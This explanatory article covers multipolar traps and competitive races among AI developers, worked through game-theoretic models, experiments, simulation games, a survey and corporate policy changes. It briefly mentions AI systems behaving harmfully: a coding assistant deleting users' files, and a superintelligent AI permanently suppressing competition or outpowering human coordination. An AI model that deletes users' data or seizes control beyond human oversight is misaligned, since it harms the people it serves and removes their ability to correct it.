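# Multipolar traps and competitive erosion among many advanced-AI actors

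## What a multipolar trap is

A multipolar trap is a situation in which competitors, each acting in its own interest, reach an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. In an arms race, for example, each country arms because its neighbours do, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. "Multipolar" means power has many centres. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

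In debates about artificial intelligence, one worry is that multipolar traps could lead to bad outcomes even if every advanced AI system does what its owner wants. When many companies and states own such systems, an owner who spends time or money on safety, or on keeping people in charge, may lose ground to owners who spend nothing on either. Competitive erosion is the gradual loss of a value or safeguard through this kind of competition.

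Much of the vocabulary comes from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it as a metaphor for the pressure that makes competitors sacrifice what they value in order to keep up. Together, the competitors cause harm that none of them intends.

### The fish farms

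The essay's most exact example is a lake. Alexander had already used it in an older text, which his blog, Slate Star Codex, republished as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

A thousand identical fish farms, each with its own owner, share a lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

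Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. The lake now carries one farm's waste, so Steve earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. In general, when *k* farms pollute, each polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm that runs its filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms polluting | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
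| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he comes out $299 ahead whatever the other 999 do. (Alexander rounds this to $300.) The others lose $999 in total, so each switched-off filter reduces the lake's total profit by $700. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, but no farmer can earn more by turning his own filter back on.

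Steve, who now regrets what happened, proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact collapses as the first arrangement did. A pact would be worth having even without all thousand farms. If 301 farms filtered and the rest polluted, each of the 301 would earn $1 a month instead of nothing. The 699 outside would earn $301 each, so every farmer has reason to want a pact but a much stronger reason to stay out of it.

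The waste is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Economists often suggest dividing a shared resource into private property, so that owners bear the damage they cause. The Slate Star Codex example uses fish farming to rule out that solution, since waste drifts from one plot of water to the next. Instead, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who doesn't filter. As evidence that farmers wouldn't filter voluntarily, the FAQ cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where crews expected that if they caught less, their rivals would take the difference.

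### Two games with different remedies

Game theorists distinguish two situations that both fit the definition of a trap. In a two-farm version of the lake example, the filter still costs $300, and each polluter's waste costs each farm $200. The first number in each cell is farm A's monthly profit and the second is farm B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B filters | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 700, 700 | 500, 800 |
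| **A pollutes** | 800, 500 | 600, 600 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting (here, polluting) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a version that is otherwise the same, a buyer offers each farm an extra $200 a month for as long as the whole lake is clean.

| Assurance game | B filters | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
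| **A filters** | 900, 900 | 500, 800 |
| **A pollutes** | 800, 500 | 600, 600 |

In this assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Both farms can still get trapped at 600 if each doubts that the other will cooperate.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will filter. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 500 + 200*p* from filtering and 600 + 200*p* from polluting, so polluting pays $100 more whatever the value of *p*. Promises and inspections therefore don't change A's choice, and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining polluters. In the assurance game, A expects 500 + 400*p* from filtering and 600 + 200*p* from polluting, so A filters if *p* is above 1/2. A credible inspection could be enough to raise *p* above that threshold.

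Alexander uses one name for both kinds. His first example of a trap is an imaginary country whose citizens give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because a rule obliges everyone to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. All of them hate it, and each would gladly stop if they expected the others to stop. This makes the country an assurance game, and much easier to fix than the lake.

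Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preliminary working paper on labour markets and AI governance, gives a narrower definition. What it calls a structural tragedy must meet five conditions: several independent actors, a choice between two options, one of which harms the other actors, an incentive to take the harmful option whatever the others do, a result that is worse for everyone than if all had shown restraint, and serious obstacles to enforcement. The third condition holds in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game. Dasdan nevertheless includes bank runs, which fit awkwardly because a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank usually has no reason to withdraw. People can easily mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma and so think the trap is harder to escape than it is.

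Repetition also complicates the prisoner's dilemma. If every farm on the big lake responded to the first switched-off filter by switching off its own for good, Steve would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in each month after that. He would switch off his filter only if he cared very little about the future. Such threats can sustain cooperation, but Dasdan notes that the standard proof requires patient players, a game without a known end and actions that everyone can observe. The threat must also be believable. One neighbour might well retaliate against another, but it is hard to imagine 999 farmers ruining themselves to punish Steve. This is one reason the number of competitors matters.

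### Changed choices and changed populations

Competition can erode a value in two ways, and the fish farms illustrate both. An incentive effect occurs when existing actors change what they choose to do because competition rewards it, as when the farmers see Steve's profits and copy him. A selection effect occurs when the set of actors changes because some grow or are copied faster than others, regardless of what anyone intends.

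To see selection alone, suppose no farmer ever changes his mind. Half of them filter on principle and half pollute out of habit. Suppose also that the polluters reinvest the extra $300 a month they earn, which lets them expand 3 percent a month faster. After two years they own about two-thirds of the lake's capacity, and after ten years about 97 percent. In evolutionary terms, polluting has higher fitness, meaning that it grows or spreads faster than filtering.

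One reply to Alexander shows why incentives and selection need separate treatment. The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that kindness has much better prospects if the figure is 95. Suppose a farmer on the lake values a dollar lost by a rival at five cents of his own money. He then counts the damage from his waste as about $51 a month, still far below the $300 he pays for the filter. He would have to value a rival's dollar at about 30 cents to keep the filter running. If the filter cost $50, though, five cents would be enough. So mild altruism can undo the incentive where a safeguard is cheap or protects a great many people. It does nothing about selection, because a kind farmer who runs the $300 filter still earns $300 less than a neighbour who doesn't, and so grows more slowly.

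A trap also differs from ordinary competition, in which only the losers end up worse off. A farmer who breeds a faster-growing fish and drives his neighbours out of business prefers that result, as his customers probably do, so no other outcome would have pleased all the competitors more. On the polluted lake, even the most successful polluter ends with nothing. But the definition covers only the competitors' interests, and whether a trap is bad for the world depends on how it affects other people. Two shops in a price war are in a trap that benefits shoppers, and if the shops agree to keep prices up, they escape it at the shoppers' expense.

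### Alexander's argument

Alexander generalises from the lake, and from a dozen or so other examples, to a process with five steps.

1. Competitors strive for some one thing, such as profit, votes or military strength.
2. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value.
3. Those who make the sacrifice gain, and the rest copy them or drop out.
4. When everyone left has made the same sacrifice, nobody is ahead any longer, and what they gave up is gone.
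5. The process begins again with the next thing of value, until nothing remains to trade away.

Competitors sacrifice different things in different cases. A garment maker who would like to pay decent wages can't, because rivals would undercut him. In one of the essay's fables, rats on a crowded island give up art because the rats who only forage leave more descendants. If only the five steps were at work, the world would be far more miserable than it is, so Alexander names four things that have held the process back. He expects technology to weaken all of them.

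Spare resources are first on Alexander's list. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they don't need to compete hard. Alexander thinks modern people live in a similar period, which he calls the "dream time", a term he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. The surplus lasts only while the population grows more slowly than the resources. Humans reproduce slowly, but minds that run on computers could multiply as fast as someone could supply hardware, until each had only enough to keep going.

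Physical limits also set a floor on how bad conditions can get. A slave owner who denies his workers food and sleep gets less work from them, so the most profitable treatment is less cruel than the worst he could inflict. Drugs, tracking devices and eventually machines that need no rest would lower that floor or remove it.

A further restraint is the need to please people. Companies must satisfy customers and attract workers, and politicians must win votes, so competition partly serves human wishes. Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation, which will lose its American buyers if quality falls too far and its pickers if wages fall too far. This protection ends wherever companies can profit without satisfying people's wishes. The plantation might use a pesticide that poisons customers without their knowledge, or a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than any person. People whose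 labour nobody needs can't put pressure on employers by leaving, and they soon have no money to spend as customers. Alexander expects a similar loss of protection in politics as propaganda techniques improve.

That leaves coordination, by which Alexander means agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but students who shun cheaters are also coordinating. He grants that technology helps, since the internet lets people find one another and organise. But he worries that coordination works only while those who coordinate hold most of the power. An AI much more capable than all of humanity would have more power than they do, and some inventions, such as untraceable markets, could put an activity beyond any government's control.

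These arguments rest on examples and give no rates or dates. They are strongest in the limiting case where machines can do any work and copying a mind costs almost nothing. How much of each restraint would survive short of that limit is an empirical question that the essay does little to answer.

Alexander still concludes that the only lasting way out is a single power controlling everything, which he calls a Gardener. In practice, this would be a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is so far ahead that it can permanently suppress all competition. This remedy is drastic and has obvious dangers of its own, but he finds the alternatives inadequate. A community could opt out and protect its values behind a wall, but it would still face the armies, goods and ideas of outsiders who had given up those values. A monarchy puts one person above the competition at home, but the country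 then depends on that person's whims and still has foreign rivals.

### What advanced AI would change

Writers who apply the argument to AI point to three changes. First, AI systems could act and improve faster than people can notice a problem or negotiate about it. Rival developers already feel pressure to trade caution for speed, and researchers have built formal models of such AI races. Second, a successful system or habit could spread in days, rather than the decades a successful family or firm needs, if it belongs to a copyable mind, a digital mind that its owner can duplicate for the cost of running it. Third, once AI can do the work of a company, an army or a ministry, the organisations that replace their people fastest may gain on the others, while the people they replace lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

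## Why rival developers trade safety for speed

Suppose two companies are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Each company can be careful or rush. The winner gains 100 if its system works, but if the system fails, it causes a catastrophe and both companies lose 100. The system fails 2 percent of the time if the winner was careful and 20 percent of the time if it rushed. When both companies make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes against a careful rival wins 90 percent of the time.

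If both companies are careful, each expects 49 from the prize and loses 2 to the risk of catastrophe, which leaves 47. A company that rushes alone expects 72 from the prize. Because it usually wins, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 18.2 percent, which reduces the company's expected payoff to 53.8. The table lists A's expected payoff first.

| Catastrophe costs 100 | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
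| **A is careful** | 47, 47 | −8.4, 53.8 |
| **A rushes** | 53.8, −8.4 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies rush and get 20 each when they could have had 47 each. The next case differs only in that each company loses 200 if there is a catastrophe.

| Catastrophe costs 200 | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45, 45 | −26.6, 35.6 |
| **A rushes** | 35.6, −26.6 | 0, 0 |

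The race has become an assurance game. Rushing against a careful rival still adds 23 to a company's expected prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 16.2 percentage points. These two effects balance when the company would lose about 142 in a catastrophe. If the loss would be larger, a selfish company would rather be careful too than rush.

Company A would still have to believe that its rival, B, is careful. At a cost of 200, A should be careful only if it is more than 74 percent sure that B is. At a cost of 1,000, 8 percent is enough. Above about 1,680, A would be careful even if B were certain to rush, because A would still win one race in ten, and each win would keep a dangerous system from coming first.

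*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found the same switch in a model of two countries. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates, and let *c* be the harm to each country if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*) times the advantage of winning is greater than *c*, and an assurance game when it is smaller. If the advantage is 100 and *x* is 0.1, the switch happens when *c* is 40.

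Some writers compare building AGI with not building it at all. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody faces any risk if both sides hold off. A side that builds alone then gains only if the probability of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss. Someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore prefer a mutual pause once the probability passes 10 percent. One commenter replied that a leader who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age may value winning about as much as they dread catastrophe, which would raise the threshold to about 50 percent.

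So the kind of game depends on payoffs that nobody has measured and that rivals may disagree about. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns against drawing conclusions from anything but the order of such payoffs. It also objects that a developer who races makes its opponents more likely to race, whereas in the tables A can't affect B's choice.

### More rivals and better information

In reality, there are more than two developers, and each can choose a level of safety between full care and full haste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which any number of teams each choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. If a team wins, *s* is the probability that its system works. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A large *μ* therefore makes capability matter more than risk-taking.

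A team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. The companies in the two-developer example have an enmity of 0.5 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, because losing to a rival whose system works is then halfway between the best and worst results. If the loss is 200, their enmity falls to a third.

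Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also raises the chance of failure by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

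Their formulas give these probabilities of catastrophe when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. For instance, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

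More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows how far ahead or behind it is, because the leader then takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it leads by 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and its system fails nine times in ten.

This result depends partly on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck to a race between two developers. Developers who learn that they are close still cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, the second effect is often larger, and public knowledge then makes the race safer. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm. If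 the loser's system adds to the danger, each developer has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions, and the overall risk rises.

Inspections could help or hurt safety, depending on what they reveal. A company that learns its rival is careful may be careful too, but one that learns its rival is only a month behind may rush.

### When developers copy success

Companies may just copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating equilibria. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who meet in pairs and race through a number of rounds. A reckless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. The mathematics comes from evolutionary biology, but this is an incentive effect, since no developer in the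 model grows or dies out.

The model behaves most like a trap when the final prize is much larger than anything developers can earn along the way. Two careful developers each get an expected 0.5 of the prize per round, while two reckless ones each get (1 − *p*) × *s*/2. When a reckless developer competes with a careful one, the reckless developer gets (1 − *p*) × *s* and the careful one gets nothing. All developers would do better in a careful population if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation leads them there only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

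The paper calls the range between those two values the dilemma zone. If recklessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers setback risks from 33 to 78 percent. At lower risks, developers earn more if all of them are reckless than if all are careful. At higher risks, careful behavior spreads on its own.

Part of the dilemma zone is an assurance game. At a risk of 70 percent, a developer facing a careful opponent gets 0.5 from care and 0.45 from recklessness, so universal care would be stable. But in a population that is half careful and half reckless, careful developers average 0.25 and reckless ones about 0.34, so most developers who imitate others will choose recklessness. By the same test, imitation in the two-developer example would favour care only when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 296, roughly twice the 142 at which the prisoner's dilemma ends.

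The model includes developers who start out careful and then copy their opponent's previous move. When the prize is large and near, this threat of retaliation doesn't change the boundaries of the dilemma zone. With more than two racers, the zone grows and the region where care spreads on its own disappears, because one reckless developer is enough to beat the rest.

If the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more, and careful strategies do well. In that case, Han and colleagues worry instead that developers will be too cautious and give up low-risk gains. They conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race will be before deciding whether to encourage caution or speed. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs, so a level of risk that suits every developer could still be terrible for everyone else.

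Recklessness also does better in the model because the careful developer gets no prize even when its reckless opponent suffers a setback. Care would do better if the survivor could go on to finish the race. The main version assumes a setback hurts only the developer responsible, though the borders for a short race are the same in a variant where all the racers share the loss.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

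Safety and speed compete for the same engineers and computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which each firm divides a limited budget between the two. When the same total industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The two-developer example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 500 and both companies are rushing. Winning is then worth −20 on average (80 from the prize minus 100 from the risk of catastrophe), and losing to a rusher is worth −100. Each company therefore expects −60 if it stays in the race and −100 if it drops out while its rival rushes on. A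 company without rivals could avoid the loss by stopping.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. She says a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why executives warn that AI could be disastrous while spending billions to build it. By this reasoning, they also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

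Whether giving firms more resources helps also depends on the critical number. Extra money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they put enough of the extra into safety to make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but when there are many, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only two or three developers.

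Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes hold back to free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments. In their model, a race to the bottom occurs when the first-mover advantage is strong enough, and occurs more easily when the firms' technologies are similar.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

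In the two-developer example, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy.

In Tan's model, whichever player deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two expected payoffs are:

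- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.8 and *I* is 10. A player would then rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But if a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so both hurry to deploy even though each expects a loss. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200 instead, the top of the region rises to 62.5, but the bottom stays at 12.5, so the greater danger does not deter either player.

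The loss cancels because Tan assumes that when a player waits, the rival deploys at that same moment with a system just as likely to fail, so waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In the two-developer example, a company that takes care against a careful rival cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 18.2 to 2 percent, so the size of the loss matters a great deal. Against a rival that is already rushing, care cuts the chance only from 20 to 18.2 percent. If that rival were certain to beat a careful company, care would not change the risk, and rushing would be better by 40 however large the loss.

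Tan's result is therefore close to the right-hand column of the earlier tables, where B rushes. In the Abraham, Kavner and Moon model too, once one country accelerates, both will bear the cost *c*, so the other accelerates as well. Tan explains the disagreement in much this way. The RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan's comparison with nuclear war rests on the same point. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter it.

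The right account at a given moment depends on what the rival would do if a developer waited. If the rival is two years behind, the leader can use some of that time to make its system safer, and the harm a catastrophe would cause again affects its decision. Tan accepts this where the leader can verify that its rival cannot deploy, but expects a rush to finish once the rival gets close.

The two accounts also differ on whether a smaller disaster would slow the race. Tan thinks it wouldn't, because it would change only what people believe about *D*. In the two-developer example, a smaller disaster could slow the race if it raised the companies' estimate of *D* from 100 to above 142 before either had committed to rushing, and if each trusted the other to reach the same conclusion.

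Even once a race is under way, the cancellation fails if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of success. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If a developer puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 10. That already covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even a system that earned nothing. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, and those who fear a catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

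### Whether safety really slows developers down

All these models assume that a developer who takes more care is slower or less likely to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. The two-developer example includes this assumption by giving a developer who rushes alone a 90 percent chance of winning. If the loss from a catastrophe is set back to 100, other values for that chance produce different games.

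| Rusher's chance of beating a careful rival | Best choice for each company |
|---|---|
| Below about 66% | Be careful, whatever the rival does |
| About 66% to 79% | Do what the rival does |
| Above about 79% | Rush, whatever the rival does |

Safety can slow a developer somewhat without creating a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing may also save less time than it seems to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out that rushed development could cause minor accidents, and that the public reaction could stall progress. Han's group leaves out a similar possibility, that unsafe work lengthens the race for everyone once people discover it.

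Safety work may also improve the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the two are hard to separate, and that fierce competition should make companies invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. In the example, if customers will pay enough extra for the careful company's system to make its prize about 14 percent larger than the rusher's, neither company gains by rushing while the other is careful, even though a lone rusher still wins nine times in ten. Rushing is still the best response to a rival that rushes, so better products turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company still needs to trust the other to be careful.

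Returns from better products can also accumulate before anyone reaches AGI. In a second RAND model, countries choose a pace at the start and earn returns in every period until AGI arrives. If the advantage of arriving first is 100, *x* is 0.1 and *c* is 20, a single contest would be a prisoner's dilemma. With those values and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each period, mutual care becomes stable once it earns a country about 2.2 more per period than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, care must earn 20 more. Sales that reward safety therefore restrain developers most while AGI still seems far away.

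However, customers can reward only the safety they notice. They will leave a company whose coding assistant deletes their files, so even a company in a hurry will fix that fault. But they can't tell whether a future system has a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that leading AI companies spend heavily on everyday reliability but neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The trade-off between safety and speed in the race models is most plausible for this kind of work, which takes time and staff now and may never increase sales.

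## How people and AI companies behave in a race

The race models show what developers would do if they maximised their payoffs or imitated whoever was doing well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid strangers to race each other online to see what people actually do. Han had also worked on the model of developers who copy success, and the experiment turns a version of it into a two-player game.

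### A race between strangers

Each player ran a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

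Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, someone who played Unsafe half the time and won a race with a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race (the average length) if both players stick to one kind of move.

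| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent there is no trap, since two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player earns less by always being reckless than by always being careful, even against a careful rival. But one Unsafe move in nine is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe. At 90 percent, that move brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

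Fernández Domingos and Han published two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 players from the second round on, the average player chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90.

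Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10 percent condition, 64.0 percent of the time. But the researchers added this condition after the first players had not behaved as their model predicted. About 69 percent of the players in it came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

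### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions were refuted, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. Among players who were roughly level and had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 90 percent higher if the rival had just made one. Players also seemed more likely to play Unsafe when they were behind. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an Unsafe move.

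These results are exploratory, because the researchers chose the comparisons after seeing the data. Anyone who examines enough relationships will find some that arose by chance, and the usual significance tests don't account for that search. Researchers can use exploratory results to decide what to test next, but such results can't confirm a theory as a successful prediction would.

The response to a rival's move is the more robust of the two results. It holds in every version of the main regression that includes the rival's move. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the increase in the odds shrinks to about a third and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). So part of the pattern reflects lasting differences between pairs, though these may have grown out of the first rounds. An experiment that scripted the rival's moves could settle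 whether one Unsafe move causes another.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. The effect of falling behind is barely significant in one version of the regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113), which differs only in leaving out each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to play it again. The rules could also explain the effect without fear of losing. Only winners risk a setback, so a player who expects to lose can play Unsafe at no risk and collect more points in every round.

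Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four types of player: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. With suitable settings, the model roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe. But the researchers chose the types to match behavior they had already observed, so the fit adds little independent support.

Two features of the design limit what we can learn about AI from the experiment. First, every player had a rival, so we can't tell whether competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone. Second, a setback harmed only the player who had it, whereas in most of the race models one developer's failure harms everybody. People might take more care if they could also ruin a stranger, or they might take less, because they would bear only part of the damage and their own caution wouldn't protect them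 from a reckless rival.

### Simulation games and expert opinion

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game that comes closer to the real setting. Four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, steer AI development over several turns. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either secret. Once a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a roll of the dice helps decide whether the system is safe.

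*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies and insurers, think-tank researchers and students. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

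When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games, states also raced through companies they backed, and in a large minority they competed directly. In quite a few games, the team in second place went beyond cutting corners and attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever accepted, although many players knew the risks well and had spent part of the game urging others to take them seriously.

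These frequencies are the impressions of the facilitators, who filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game and built a race into it. Teams have victory conditions, and companies outrun governments that don't act early. A team that waits near the end has few turns left to benefit from it, and a bad dice roll causes no real deaths. The games are therefore better evidence that people will race under such rules despite knowing the danger than they are of how often real developers would race.

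Experts also take racing seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 24 risks in the survey included "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

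The experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. Losses of $100 billion or a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk, the average estimate fell to 7 percent, a drop of nearly 60 percent, compared with about 44 percent for dangerous capabilities. The experts apparently think the risk from racing is easier to reduce than some other dangers, although each had to imagine what those efforts would be.

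Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so these figures come from people who already worked on the subject. When all the experts picked their three most worrying risks, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The survey is also not entirely independent of the other evidence, since Saeri co-wrote the study of the simulation games and Han is one of the survey's many co-authors.

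### Commitments that companies weakened

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. A new clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival at the frontier of AI releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

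Competition plainly shaped the clause, since a rival's release triggers it. But a company with no interest in market share might want the same rule, because refusing to help someone build a weapon prevents less harm when a rival's model already helps anyone who asks. The clause also resembles the strategy of copying the other player's last move, and it might deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, because the rival could expect to lose any advantage it gained. But if every company adopted such a clause, one company's lapse could lead them all to loosen their safeguards. Adopting the clause required little of OpenAI and did not in itself remove any safeguard.

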